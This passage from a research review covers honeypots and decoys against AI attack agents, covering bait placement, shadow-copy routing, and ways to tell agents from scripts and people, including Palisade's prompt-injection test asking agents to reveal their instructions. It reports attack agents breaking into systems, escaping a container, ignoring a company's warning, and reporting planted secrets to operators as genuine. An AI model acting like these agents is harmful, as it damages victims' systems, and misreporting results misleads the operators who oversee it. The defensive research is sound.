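Keeping an agent busy also doesn't necessarily protect the real system. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a honeypot that adapts its fake replies to the agent's earlier actions. (AgentSnare, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), instead adds fake files and services during the attack.) The researchers placed the AgentTrap honeypot beside a real, vulnerable part of a web application. It reduced the success rate of eight agents against the real target from 95.8% to 79.2%, a useful reduction, but most attacks still succeeded.

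Agents that stay may also give false information. Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026), in *Stinging the Swarm*, let 2,400 agents attack a simulated water-pump controller, all with the same destructive goal and the same underlying model. Many filled in the system's forms with invented organisation names, such as "ABC Corporation", and agents ordered to conceal themselves typically said they were doing routine maintenance. Their actions were a better guide to their goal, since they mostly tried to change the pump's speed and setpoint. But those actions still need careful interpretation, because agents were also very active in another part of the controller's memory, and Dell'Omo and Voltani attribute that activity to the decoy's own lures.

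## Which bait do AI agents take?

An attack agent can only take bait it comes across, so a defender has to decide where to put the bait as well as what it should look like. Bait away from an intruder's route can work on humans because they are curious, but an agent that already has a way to reach its goal may have no reason to look around.

### Bait beside the path and bait on it

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this on a mock web service that stored records. The agent's goal was to export the records, which required a key. The service had one real weakness, a debugging page that gave the key to anyone who requested it. In two of three sessions, Ghifiardi also planted decoys, including a backup file with a canary credential and a fake internal service mentioned in the site's documentation.

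The agent, which ran on a model with 9.7 billion parameters, touched none of the decoys. It read the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests, which took about a minute. In the session without decoys, it also found the key but failed to export the records because it tried wrong addresses until its three minutes ran out, not because a defence stopped it.

This is a single counterexample to the claim that agents always take bait. The two sessions with decoys used the same random seed, number of requests and number of tokens, so they probably amount to little more than one observation. The attack was also very short. Agents nearly always touched a canary in Tracebit's cloud tests, perhaps because those attacks were longer and gave agents more chances to run into one.

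Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put the bait in its place. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked three versions of the service 20 times each. In the version with bait, the debugging page gave out a canary credential. If a client used the credential, the service cut that client off for 15 minutes.

| What the debugging page returned | Agent stole the records | Service cut the agent off |
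|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A canary credential | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one session that the service didn't cut off, the agent read the bait but then submitted a key the service didn't recognise, and it soon ran out of turns.

The middle row shows that ordinary hardening, in this case just removing the leak, prevented the 20 thefts as well as the bait did. Comparing only the first and last rows would miss this. The bait added detection. Without it, the service would have been secure, but the defender would have had no clear sign of who had tried to steal from it.

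Ghifiardi concludes that traps have to be on the attacker's path. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of position. The second experiment used a different model and a different task, and it removed the real key, so the agent had nothing better to take. The instructions also told the agent which pages to look at, which practically sent it to the credential, so the 19 of 20 result is little evidence of whether it would have found the credential by itself. Both models were small, there was only one target, and zero thefts in 20 sessions is compatible with a true theft rate of up to 16.1%.

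### Planning bait from the source code

Ghifiardi could put the bait exactly where the leak had been because Ghifiardi had created the leak. A real defender who knew about a leak would simply close it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a way to guess where attackers will go without knowing what the flaw is:

1. Before any attack, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) reads the application's code and settings, probes a test copy, and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to try something.
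2. A second agent, running on the same model, turns the list into lures. These are decoy pages, fake services, hints that point to them, and honeytokens.
3. Automatic checks reject any plan that would interfere with the real application. For example, a decoy page can't use an address that the application already uses.
4. During an attack, an ordinary program called the router watches each client. If a client sends something that looks like an attack, or asks for many pages that don't exist, the router marks it as a suspect.
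5. The router marks a client as a confirmed attacker if it uses a honeytoken, opens a decoy page or fake service, or sends an attack to one of the places at the top of the list.
6. From then on, the router sends all of that client's new requests to a shadow copy, an isolated duplicate of the application with its own storage and a fake secret. It never moves the client back.

Planning took a median of 7 to 16 minutes per application and cost a little over $2. The defender doesn't run a language model during the attack.

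The researchers tested the system on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of 40 critical flaws in real web applications, and on 20 similar tasks that they built after designing the defence. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX. Each attacker had one counted run per task under each condition.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Planned bait and router | With extra lures and stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
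| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Each figure is the number of tasks in which the attacker compromised the real application. The first row is the weakest evidence because the researchers developed the defence against this attacker on these tasks, and the same model planned it. The last row is the strongest because neither the attacker nor the tasks influenced the defence's design. In the middle row, nine of the 40 tasks had no valid run with the planned bait, mostly because ARTEX used a prohibited web tool.

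The last column adds rules that confirm an attacker sooner and a language model that places new lures during the attack. The improvement from 5 to 1 isn't statistically significant. The new lures could hardly have protected the real application anyway, because the model places them only after the router has moved the attacker to the shadow copy.

Bait was responsible for fewer than half of the confirmations in the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the planned bait. The router confirmed the attacker 28 times because it had attacked a place on the list, 15 times because it had contacted a fake service, and 8 times because it had opened a decoy page. A honeytoken was never the deciding signal. A conventional filter with the same list might have caught the attacker in those 28 runs without any deception.

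The bait mattered more as a backup, because the planning model had listed the vulnerable code in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. Six of the misses were on applications that ARTEX had broken into when there was no defence. The router still caught ARTEX in all six, because ARTEX first took a lure or attacked another place on the list. In one case, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent upload page before it opened a decoy 133 seconds into the attack. An agent that went straight to an unlisted flaw would have touched neither the bait nor any place on the list.

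### What a defender can watch on the shadow copy

In the ARTEX experiments, the benchmark's grading program checked both the real application and the shadow copy, so the researchers know where attacks succeeded. With the planned bait, ARTEX exploited the shadow copy in 14 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. It broke into the shadow copy in 22 of the 30 tasks that it had completed without a defence and that also had a valid run with the planned bait, so in most of these tasks the defence diverted a successful attack to a harmless target.

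Sending an attacker to a shadow copy is very useful for research honeypots because the attack succeeds there, and the defender can see how the exploit works and what the agent does next. If the defender blocks the attack instead, the log shows only the attempt. The router typically confirmed ARTEX after five or six requests and 20 to 27 seconds, and the shadow copy then handled well over 90% of its requests. On the new tasks, ARTEX's traffic continued for a median of nearly 25 minutes after confirmation. The grading program confirmed that many of these attacks achieved something, so the long sessions weren't simply stalls.

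The main risk is that attacks reach the real application before the router confirms the attacker. This happened in 2 of ARTEX's 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, though none of those attacks succeeded. Identifying the attacker's requests was also easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the attacker had its own entrance to the application. On the open internet, an attacker that changed its address would look like a new client, with no record of its earlier requests.

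The researchers didn't test a router that blocks every confirmed attacker by returning an error, which would be the equivalent of the middle row in Ghifiardi's table. Without that test, we can't tell whether moving attackers to a shadow copy protects the application any better than blocking them does. The clear advantage of the shadow copy over blocking is that the defender can watch what attackers do there.

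### How much zero out of 30 proves

ARTEX had broken into 30 applications when they were undefended, but it compromised none of them when they were defended. A defence that sometimes fails can also succeed 30 times in a row, so this result doesn't show that the defence is almost perfect.

Suppose the attacker has a probability p of getting through on each task. The chance that it fails 30 times running is (1 − p)³⁰. If p is 5%, this is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so a defence that lets through one attack in 20 would stop all 30 attacks in about a fifth of such experiments. If p is 11.6%, the chance is 0.884³⁰, or about 2.5%. The researchers' standard 95% confidence interval has an upper end of 11.6% because it excludes rates so high that a result this good would happen less than 2.5% of the time. At 11.6%, ARTEX would break into three or four applications out of 30 on average.

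The researchers also give an upper end of 7.0% for all 51 valid runs. But the other 21 runs were on tasks that ARTEX hadn't completed without a defence, so its failure there is weaker evidence that the defence works. Neither figure covers other attackers or a busy website with thousands of users.

### False secrets reported as genuine

Bait can also mislead the agent's operator. Across both versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret to its operator as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In 20 of these it had no working exploit, so the false success came entirely from a lure.

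The researchers' software extracted one secret-like value from each run's results, and in 55 of the 110 valid runs that value was planted. ARTEX reported the planted value as genuine in 30 of those 55 runs. In another 7, it questioned the value, usually because it had checked whether the application behaved consistently. In the other 18, the value appeared only in a tool's raw output, and ARTEX never recorded it as a finding.

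These numbers are somewhat rough because the reports were sorted into categories in a single pass, with a language model's help, and no second person or model sorted them independently. The extra lures in the augmented version may have produced more false reports, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The forewarned Claude Opus 4.8 submitted none of the planted secrets, so how well this kind of bait works seems to depend heavily on the attacker.

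An agent's false report to its operator could help a defender more than wasting the attacker's computing time. The operator may stop the attack because it seems to have succeeded. If the operator instead tries to use the planted secret, the defender gets a second alarm, this time triggered by the person or program directing the agent. The study didn't track whether anyone later tried to use the secrets.

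### Older ways to move an attacker

The shadow copy is an old idea. In *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots*, Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues (2005) put detectors in front of a web server to send suspicious requests to a shadow of it. The shadow shared all its data with the real server but contained additional checks. If a request was an attack, the shadow undid any changes the request had made. If it was harmless, the shadow answered it properly, and the user might notice only a slight delay.

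This meant that false alarms did little harm, so the detectors could be oversensitive. The modern design lacks this advantage because its shadow copy has separate storage, and a legitimate user whom the router sends there by mistake stays there. But the 2005 system revealed little about an intruder's plans, because it stopped attacks as soon as it detected them. The prototype also detected only attacks that corrupt a program's memory.

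Honey-patches, which date from 2014, are closer to what *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes. A honey-patch fixes a known flaw in the real server but leaves it open in a decoy. Anyone who tries to exploit the flaw ends up in the decoy, where the attack appears to work but yields false information. This bait is very precise because few legitimate users would ever trigger it. But the defender must already know about the flaw, whereas the newer system tries to protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

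### Bait that has to hold an agent's attention

Most bait for AI agents is harder to make work, because no router diverts the attacker and the real target stays within reach. The bait has to confuse the agent or keep it occupied for the whole attack.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, planted misleading text in files, web pages and other places that an agent reads. They describe 15 techniques in six groups. Some hide a weakness, send the agent after a false one, or try to make it give up. Others trick it into running code on the attacker's machine, which raises separate legal and safety questions.

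They first gave 4,233 altered items to three attack agents and had another language model judge whether each item had worked. Average success rates ranged from 55% for agents running on GPT-4o to 68% for agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is a fairly low bar. A misinformation item counted as a success if the false information got into the agent's notes, even though the agent might later reject it. Because the agents were given the items, the test also didn't measure whether they would have found them on their own.

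In the second test, PentestGPT running on GPT-4o attacked 11 practice machines, three times each with ten planted items and three times without. It never even identified a way in when the items were present, which is the basis for the claim of 100% protection. But it also failed to break into four of the machines when the items were absent.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defences, using an agent built on GPT-4o. When the attacker described the techniques in the agent's instructions, the bait's success rate fell from 84% to 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of the harmless items, so it could hardly have attacked anything. Combining several detectors worked better. The agent then fell for 14% of the bait and rejected 25% of the harmless items.

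Newer models seem to handle such bait much better. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 pieces of bait from earlier research, mainly *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, and planted them all in 15 applications from CVE-Bench. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, attacked each application three times through a recent version of PentestGPT. At least one attack succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application when there was no defence, and also in 29 when the bait was present.

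Eight of the 13 caused no visible reaction, and the other five cost the agent only one or two extra actions. Wang and colleagues looked through the agents' records to see why:

- Six had nothing to do with the idea the agent was pursuing at the time.
- Five offered something to investigate, such as an account or a file, but the agent dropped it after one or two checks.
- Two came up against better evidence from the real application, where the agent already had an attack that worked.

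This doesn't directly refute the 2025 results, because Wang and colleagues used only one or two examples of most techniques and moved them into web pages, where some may work less well. But the reasons fit Ghifiardi's first experiment, in which an agent with a real key didn't need a fake one.

AgentSnare tries to solve these problems by building the decoy as the agent explores it. Hints in the application lead to what looks like a maintenance login. Behind it, a small language model generates files, passwords and services that match what the agent seems to be looking for. An ordinary program records everything generated so far and uses that record to answer repeated requests, so the decoy stays consistent.

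| Defence | Combinations with a successful attack on the real application | Share of the agents' tool calls spent on the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 | – |
| 13 pieces of fixed bait | 29 of 60 | – |
| Cowrie | 19 of 60 | 15.6% |
| HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model | 13 of 60 | 28.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 | 49.9% |

The last three used the same hints and the same kind of login, so the difference between them comes from what the agent found inside. After entering AgentSnare's decoy, agents sent 57.2% of their remaining actions there. They relied on evidence from the decoy in 89.5% of their announcements that they had completed the task.

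No attack succeeded, which is a little surprising because the agents still spent around half of their calls elsewhere. This may be partly because an agent that thinks it has already succeeded has less reason to keep trying to exploit the real flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 accounted for 24 of the 29 successes without a defence, so the result depends mostly on these two models.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, using another model as the attacker. It exploited 6 of the 15 applications when there was no defence and none when the full system was running. When a stronger general-purpose model wrote the decoy without the record, the attacker exploited 4. With the record restored, it exploited 1. These numbers are small, but consistency seems to matter more than using a stronger model to write the decoy.

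Rouxii, the agent that looks for honeypots, made 39.6% of its calls to the decoy when running on GPT-5.4, and exploited none of the applications. It had exploited only 3 of 15 without a defence, so this is weak evidence of protection. Suspicion made Rouxii more careful about claiming success, though it still used the decoy. Of the successes it announced, 77.6% relied on the decoy, compared with 96.5% for an unsuspecting agent on the same model.

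*AgentTrap*, whose adaptive decoy is a single fake entry point, found a much smaller effect. Each of the eight agents ran on two models and attacked three times with each, giving 48 runs per condition. Agents succeeded in 46 runs (95.8%) without the decoy and 38 (79.2%) with it. Two agents accounted for six of the eight lost successes, while four succeeded every time in both conditions. With fixed bait in the same place, agents succeeded in 44 runs. The real flaw was evidently easy to find and exploit, so the decoy had to divert agents from a target that almost all of them could already break into.

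It would be a mistake to rank these systems by their headline percentages, because they measured different things:

| Study | What counted as a successful attack | Without bait | With bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayzenshteyn and colleagues | Breaking into a machine at least once in three runs | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Wang and colleagues | Exploiting the real application at least once in three runs | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
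| *AgentTrap* | Retrieving a secret through the real flaw in a single run | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (ARTEX, new tasks) | Compromising the real application in a single run | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In the study in the last row, ARTEX compromised nothing even though the bait was fixed, while Wang and colleagues found fixed bait useless. The results differ because a single touch was enough in the ARTEX study, where the router then moved ARTEX away for good. The bait that Wang and colleagues tested had to divert an agent and keep it diverted. Five of their 13 pieces did draw an action or two, which would have been enough to trigger a router or an alarm.

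A defender who only needs the agent to touch the bait once can therefore use simple bait, as long as it is somewhere the agent is likely to go. Bait meant to keep an agent busy while a real target is within reach has to fit what the agent is trying to do and still look real when the agent checks it.

### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

All of this relies on the old assumption that only intruders touch bait. That is reasonable for employees, who mostly know which passwords are theirs, but less safe when a company's own AI agents use the same systems.

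In another set of experiments, Ghifiardi ran teams of attacking agents alongside one legitimate agent. In one experiment, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still looked at the debugging page. It used the credential it found there instead of its own, and the service cut it off as it would an attacker.

This happened once, with a model of only 4 billion parameters. With the 9.7-billion-parameter model, a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone in one experiment, and ran out of time in another. These experiments are far too few to estimate a rate, and a more capable model might follow its instructions more reliably. Still, the bait that works best on an attacker looks useful and is in an obvious place, so a helpful agent with a vague task could easily find it too.

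Ghifiardi treats the use of bait as strong evidence but not proof, and chooses responses that are narrow and easy to reverse. The service in these experiments blocks only the client that used the canary, and only for 15 minutes. In a test on Google's cloud, a client that logged in to a honeypot lost access to the real service within 303 milliseconds, even though it held a valid key. A second client completed all 100 of its requests after the block.

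A narrow response requires the defender to tell clients apart, and if the service identifies them by network address, blocking one may block everyone who shares that address. It also leaves the rest of an attacking team at work. In one experiment, the service cut off three of five attackers 39 to 59 seconds after giving them the bait, while the other two kept their access. None of them stole anything, but the defence had little to do with that, because all 90 of their attempts to export the records went to an address that didn't exist.

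The one-way move to a shadow copy is harder to defend by this standard. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a program that followed links like an ordinary visitor was never moved to the shadow copy in 117 runs. But it didn't log in, search or upload anything, and it wasn't an AI agent carrying out a task. The researchers advise operators to expect some mistakes and to keep a way to release a client.

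That advice would matter even more for industrial equipment, though none of these studies tested bait there. A customer who lands on the shadow copy of a shop might lose an order, but if a waterworks moved its own maintenance agent to a shadow copy, the agent could report that it had closed a valve that was still open. Even a 15-minute block could be dangerous if the agent was adjusting a chemical dose. Bait in such a plant would be safer if it raised an alarm and left the decision to an operator.

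## How can a honeypot tell an AI agent from a script or a person?

A honeypot on the open internet records mostly scripts, so an operator who wants to study AI agents first needs a way to tell them apart from both scripts and people. Vetterl identified people by asking for a typed digit, but that won't separate them from agents, because a language model can read a digit as easily as a person can.

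Until recently, hardly anyone had tried to use honeypots to tell AI agents from scripts or people. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote in May that knowledge of attack agents' signatures and behaviour was "almost entirely lacking". They asked people who already run honeypots to start collecting data on agents.

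### Palisade Research's honeypot

*Say Shibboleth* traces honeypots for AI agents to late 2024, when two groups introduced the idea at about the same time. One group wanted to make agents sabotage themselves. The other, at Palisade Research, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to get agents to reveal that they were AI, and made the first public attempt to count them on the internet.

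Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe how it worked. They modified the SSH honeypot Cowrie so that it appeared to run a vulnerable version of SSH, and changed its default accounts and replies to make it more convincing. They ran it at ten addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that suggested government and defence work, and made sure that Shodan and a similar search engine, Censys, listed it. The honeypot then tested its visitors in three steps:

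1. It displayed text written for a language model in its login banner, in the output of common commands and in some files. The text asked for a small, harmless action that a visitor could perform only by understanding the request.
2. If the visitor complied, the honeypot asked it to reveal its original instructions.
3. The researchers checked how quickly the visitor had responded.

Reworr and Volkov tested this in the laboratory on agents running GPT-4o, now an old model. The agents performed a harmless action more readily than they revealed their instructions, so the honeypot asks for the action first. The agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas human testers needed several seconds to read the request and type an answer.

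Neither the text test nor the timing test is enough by itself. A curious person can read the text and follow its instructions. Timing rules out most people but not scripts, since Reworr and Volkov found that most automated attacks on their honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds. They assumed that a script would fail the text test and a person would fail the timing test, so only an agent would pass both.

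The assumption about scripts seems safer than the one about speed. An agent would look like a person if it ran on a slow model or its operator added delays. A person who pastes the honeypot's output into a chatbot and types the answer back would also pass the text test without being an autonomous agent.

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 "potential" agents, meaning visitors that complied with the text. Palisade calls an agent "confirmed" only if it was also fast enough.

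Reworr and Volkov describe two of the eight detections. One visitor complied with the text and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but didn't reveal its instructions. The other also complied but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers think it was probably a person who happened to play along.

Palisade Research's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones up to December 2025. The 14 came from only seven addresses. Two neighbouring addresses produced six of them and a third address produced four, and none of these ten passed the timing test. The 14 detections could therefore be as few as six visitors. The figures also end seven months before the release of ARTEX, so they are weak evidence of how common agents are now.

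### One agent in a million attempts

Eight agents in 8,130,731 attempts is about one in a million. At that rate, even a test that sounds accurate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a test flags every agent but wrongly flags one script in a thousand. It would raise about 8,131 false alarms (8,130,723 × 0.001) and 8 correct ones, so an operator would find about one agent for every thousand alarms investigated.

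A second test with the same error rate would remove most of the false alarms if it were independent of the first, meaning that a script that triggers the first test is no more likely than any other script to trigger the second. It would wrongly flag only 8,131 × 0.001 ≈ 8 of the remaining scripts, leaving the operator with 16 alarms, half of them correct. But each test may also miss some agents. If each caught 80% of them, the two together would catch 64%, or about five of the eight.

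Palisade's two tests don't combine this well against scripts, because the timing test is mainly useful for removing people, and most scripts are fast enough to pass it. If the first test wrongly flagged 8,131 scripts and 90% of them passed the timing test, about 7,318 would remain.

The text test can rule out scripts almost on its own. Only eight attempts passed it, so it wrongly flagged at most one attempt in a million. A test based on vaguer signs, such as unusual commands or high speed, would probably flag far more attempts wrongly, and an operator would have to measure its error rate on ordinary traffic before trusting it.

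The same test is far more useful where agents are more common. If one visitor in a hundred were an agent, 100,000 visitors would include 1,000 agents. The test, which wrongly flags one script in a thousand, would raise 99 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct. This is a good reason to look for agents on decoys that few ordinary scripts visit.

How common agents appear also depends on whether the operator counts attempts or visitors. The busiest address on Palisade Research's dashboard made 156,368 attempts, so agents would appear to be a larger share of visitors than of attempts.

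### Why the true number is probably higher

Palisade's honeypot could detect only agents that saw its text. A visitor has to log in to see the text in files and command output, and in Vetterl's Cambridge experiment only about one connection in 300 used a valid login. If Palisade's traffic was similar, most of its eight million attempts ended without a successful login.

An agent that saw the text could also have ignored it. According to *Say Shibboleth*, developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist instructions from untrusted text. Newer agents may also treat such instructions as a sign of a trap, since prompt injection roughly doubled the rate at which agents recognized the honeypot in *Honeyval*. Those agents had been warned that they might meet a honeypot, so unwarned agents might be less suspicious. Still, this test may drive away the agents it is meant to detect.

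An operator can also test whether a visitor understands text without telling it to do anything. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues developed honeytokens for language models, and most of their techniques don't rely on prompt injection. For example, a honeypot could describe a fake password in an ordinary sentence, where a script that searches for a fixed pattern would miss it. A visitor that used the password would show that it could read. This should work even on a model that refuses instructions from strangers, but a person could also pass, so the operator would still need another way to rule people out.

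A firewall may block an agent before any such test can begin. *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab* (Schoenhentz, 2026) describes an agent attacking a practice Windows network that contained a honeypot made by Trapster, the article's publisher. The honeypot detected the agent's first network scan, and the firewall blocked its address. This is a good result for a defender who wants to stop an attack, but a person or a script could have run the same kind of scan, so the defender could not tell from the log that the visitor was an AI agent.

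Others would never visit the honeypot. Palisade imitated only SSH servers, which aren't among ARTEX's main targets. Reworr and Volkov also point out that attackers who go after better-protected targets may use methods their honeypot doesn't capture.

The honeypot therefore probably missed some agents. But the count of eight isn't strictly a minimum, because it probably includes a person. The three confirmed agents are a safer minimum for the longer period.

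### Decoys that receive the agent's instructions

By 2026, honeypot operators were reporting AI agents on other kinds of decoy. The best evidence comes from honeypots that pose as a model server. When attackers try to steal computing time from one to run an agent, they send it the agent's instructions, which other honeypots never receive.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys that records nearly two billion interactions a day. Sugue (2026), in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target*, reports that someone used an exposed model server in this network to run a team of agents. Their tasks included guessing passwords on file servers, finding open ports and thinking up cryptocurrency frauds. The attacker also created a chat channel where the agents could share scan results and help each other plan their next steps. This is strong evidence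 of agents because AWS could see their tasks directly instead of inferring them from the attacks.

Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes an operator who sent instructions for an agent to an exposed model server. The operator gave the agent a role and told it that it had full legal authorisation, but the accompanying messages were only test strings such as "hello". The requests therefore show that someone was preparing an agent, but not that it attacked anyone.

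A visitor can also be an agent without being an attacker. In August 2026, SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* described a fake model server that someone else had added to a service offering "free" language models. The server then received a genuine session from a coding agent, including the session history, file contents and a list of the agent's tools. The agent's user was probably a programmer who didn't know the server was a honeypot, but an operator who treated every visitor as hostile would have recorded the session as an attack.

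### Judging agents by their behaviour

Most operators see only an agent's actions. MadPot also recorded the most detailed example of this kind, on a decoy posing as an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for AI agents to connect to tools and data. AWS gave the decoy fake tools that appeared to retrieve cloud credentials and run commands.

Sugue reports that the visitor asked for a list of the tools and used the right one to steal fake credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection over SSH. In 12.7 minutes it carried out 94 actions without a syntax error, and it tried five ways of getting data out, switching when one failed.

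AWS concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was an autonomous agent. It argues that a person couldn't have understood the unfamiliar tools so quickly, and that a fixed script wouldn't have known how to use them. AWS accepts that a carefully written script could have been as fast (Faisal, 2026, *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*).

Moderate confidence that the visitor was an agent seems about right. The 348 milliseconds is weaker evidence than it looks, since Palisade's laboratory agents needed around 1.7 seconds. A faster model might explain the difference, but so might a script that looks for tools with promising names. The five methods are better evidence, although a script can also contain a list of alternatives. The main evidence for an agent is that the visitor did all of this in one session on a system nobody had seen before.

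The cloud security company Sysdig says it captured its first intrusion driven by an AI agent on May 10, 2026. The attacker broke into an exposed programming notebook and copied an internal database in under an hour. Sysdig says that after the break-in, a language model chose the attacker's actions in real time. The published speeds don't prove this, because a skilled person or a good script could also do this in an hour.

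Response times can be hard to measure when an attacker spreads its requests across many addresses. In that intrusion, the attacker sent 12 requests to cloud services from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. A honeypot that groups requests by address would have recorded 11 visitors and had only one gap between requests to measure.

Sysdig soon reported two more cases. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes a May 29 attack in which the intruder exploited the same notebook software and escaped from its container, which was meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer. The other was an extortion attack in late June by an attacker Sysdig calls JadePuffer. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent diagnosed a failed login in 31 seconds. It also encrypted 1,342 configuration items but never saved the key, so the victim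 couldn't have recovered them even by paying.

Diagnosing an error is better evidence of an agent than speed is, because a script can deal only with failures its author foresaw. But an alert person could perhaps have fixed a login in 31 seconds. People can also forget to save a key, so that mistake doesn't show whether the attacker was an agent or a person. The Next Web claims in its headline that there was "no human at the keyboard", while CyberScoop reports that the agent didn't accomplish every step.

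Comments in captured code are weaker evidence of an AI agent. They may suggest that a model wrote the code, as one did for the attacks on Siemens controllers, but they don't indicate that a model was choosing the steps during the attack.

daily.dev's *Catching AI red teamers in the wild* provides less convincing evidence. It describes a web honeypot that received 58 requests in 19 minutes from a single exit node of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The researcher who ran the honeypot concluded that the visitor was an AI agent because it switched between tools, extracted fake credentials from comments in web pages, changed strategy and sent requests in bursts. But many people can share a Tor exit node, so some of the switching could have come from different visitors. A person could also easily send requests at the average rate of one every 20 seconds.

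Some honeypot reports cover attacks on AI systems but don't identify AI attackers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* uses "AI-native post-exploitation" to mean tools adapted for attacking AI systems, not attacks by agents. AlienVault OTX's *AI-Native security platform* describes a decoy MCP server that about 1,000 sources contacted between May and July 2026. Of these, 596 used the protocol and 24 exploited the server. Ordinary software can use MCP too, so none of these numbers is a count of agents. But such a decoy gets so little traffic that any agents among its visitors would be much easier to find than among millions of SSH attempts.

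### Cases where the answer is known

A honeypot operator can rarely check whether a suspected agent was one. Two attacks on real systems are useful because evidence from the attacker's side later showed whether an agent was responsible.

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar's *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* recounts that Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent, and that OpenAI then confirmed this, saying it was an OpenAI test agent. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that 700 agents took part and that they ignored a warning from the company. A honeypot operator who identified agents by their reactions to text might have missed them.

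The second case involves Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) reports that an attacker used it against universities in East Asia in September and left the control server open, exposing the prompts and the agents' output. These records showed that the attacker supplied the targets and a goal, and that the agents chose the steps.

One of these operations took 148 consecutive actions against a database over about 16 hours, or one every six and a half minutes on average, and still failed. Some of those actions may have involved many requests, but an agent working at this pace could easily fail Palisade's timing test.

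### Scripts, people and agents compared

No study has observed AI agents, scripts and people in the same honeypot and measured everything that might distinguish them. The figures below come from very different settings, so they show only what each kind of attacker can do.

| | Scripts | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Reworr and Volkov: most responded in under 1.7 seconds | Reworr and Volkov: several seconds to respond | Reworr and Volkov: about 1.7 seconds in the laboratory. AWS: an average of 8 seconds per action. Cairn: 6.5 minutes |
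| Persistence | No comparable figure | Forescout: TwoNet attacked the decoy waterworks for about 27 hours | Cairn: 16 hours on one failed operation |
| Repetition | Palisade Research: 156,368 attempts from one address, presumably a script | Tularosa: participants with unannounced decoys had nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group, but this was not statistically significant | ARTEX: 31,409 requests to a page that didn't exist |
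| Adaptation | Vetterl: visitors typed the digit only 99 times after 78,493 valid logins | Tularosa: 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones | AWS: five methods of getting data out in one session |

Repetition is a poor way to tell agents from scripts, because agents often use scripts. ARTEX sent its 31,409 requests in just over two minutes, far too quickly for a model to have evaluated each one. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reports an even faster burst of 56 cloud requests in 141 milliseconds during an AI-run intrusion. Such speeds are evidence of automation, but a defender needs other evidence to show that an AI directed it.

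Persistence doesn't reliably separate agents from people either. An agent doesn't get tired, but it may stop early because it has succeeded or run out of budget. Persistence also depends on the decoys, so a long visit may reflect the honeypot as much as the visitor. In tests by Tracebit (2026), OpenAI's Astra spent an average of 9 minutes attacking a cloud environment without deception and 81 minutes when it contained several kinds of deception.

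The pattern of pauses might be more useful than the average speed. In the AWS case, about a quarter of the actions were less than half a second apart (Antipov, 2026, *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*). The longest pauses lasted 30 to 68 seconds and came when the visitor changed tactics. The web honeypot also recorded bursts separated by pauses. An agent that sends several commands at once, reads the results and then decides what to do next would be expected to produce this pattern, but a person who runs a script, reads its output and starts another could produce much the same one. Two sightings without confirmation from the attacker's side are not enough to set a threshold.

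Adaptation is the best way to rule out scripts, and a person would find it hard to adapt very quickly many times in a row. A honeypot's operator would therefore need to record what the visitor changed and how long it took. Even then, a session may not fit one category. ARTEX's human operators sometimes step in and its agents run ordinary tools, so a honeypot may record a person, a model and a script in the same attack.

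## What should a honeypot log, and can the log identify the attacking model?

An operator can tell apart a person, a model and a script in the same attack only from what the honeypot recorded at the time. The four main rules for keeping such records are older than AI agents, but all of them matter more when the attacker acts within seconds and writes free text.

### Four old rules

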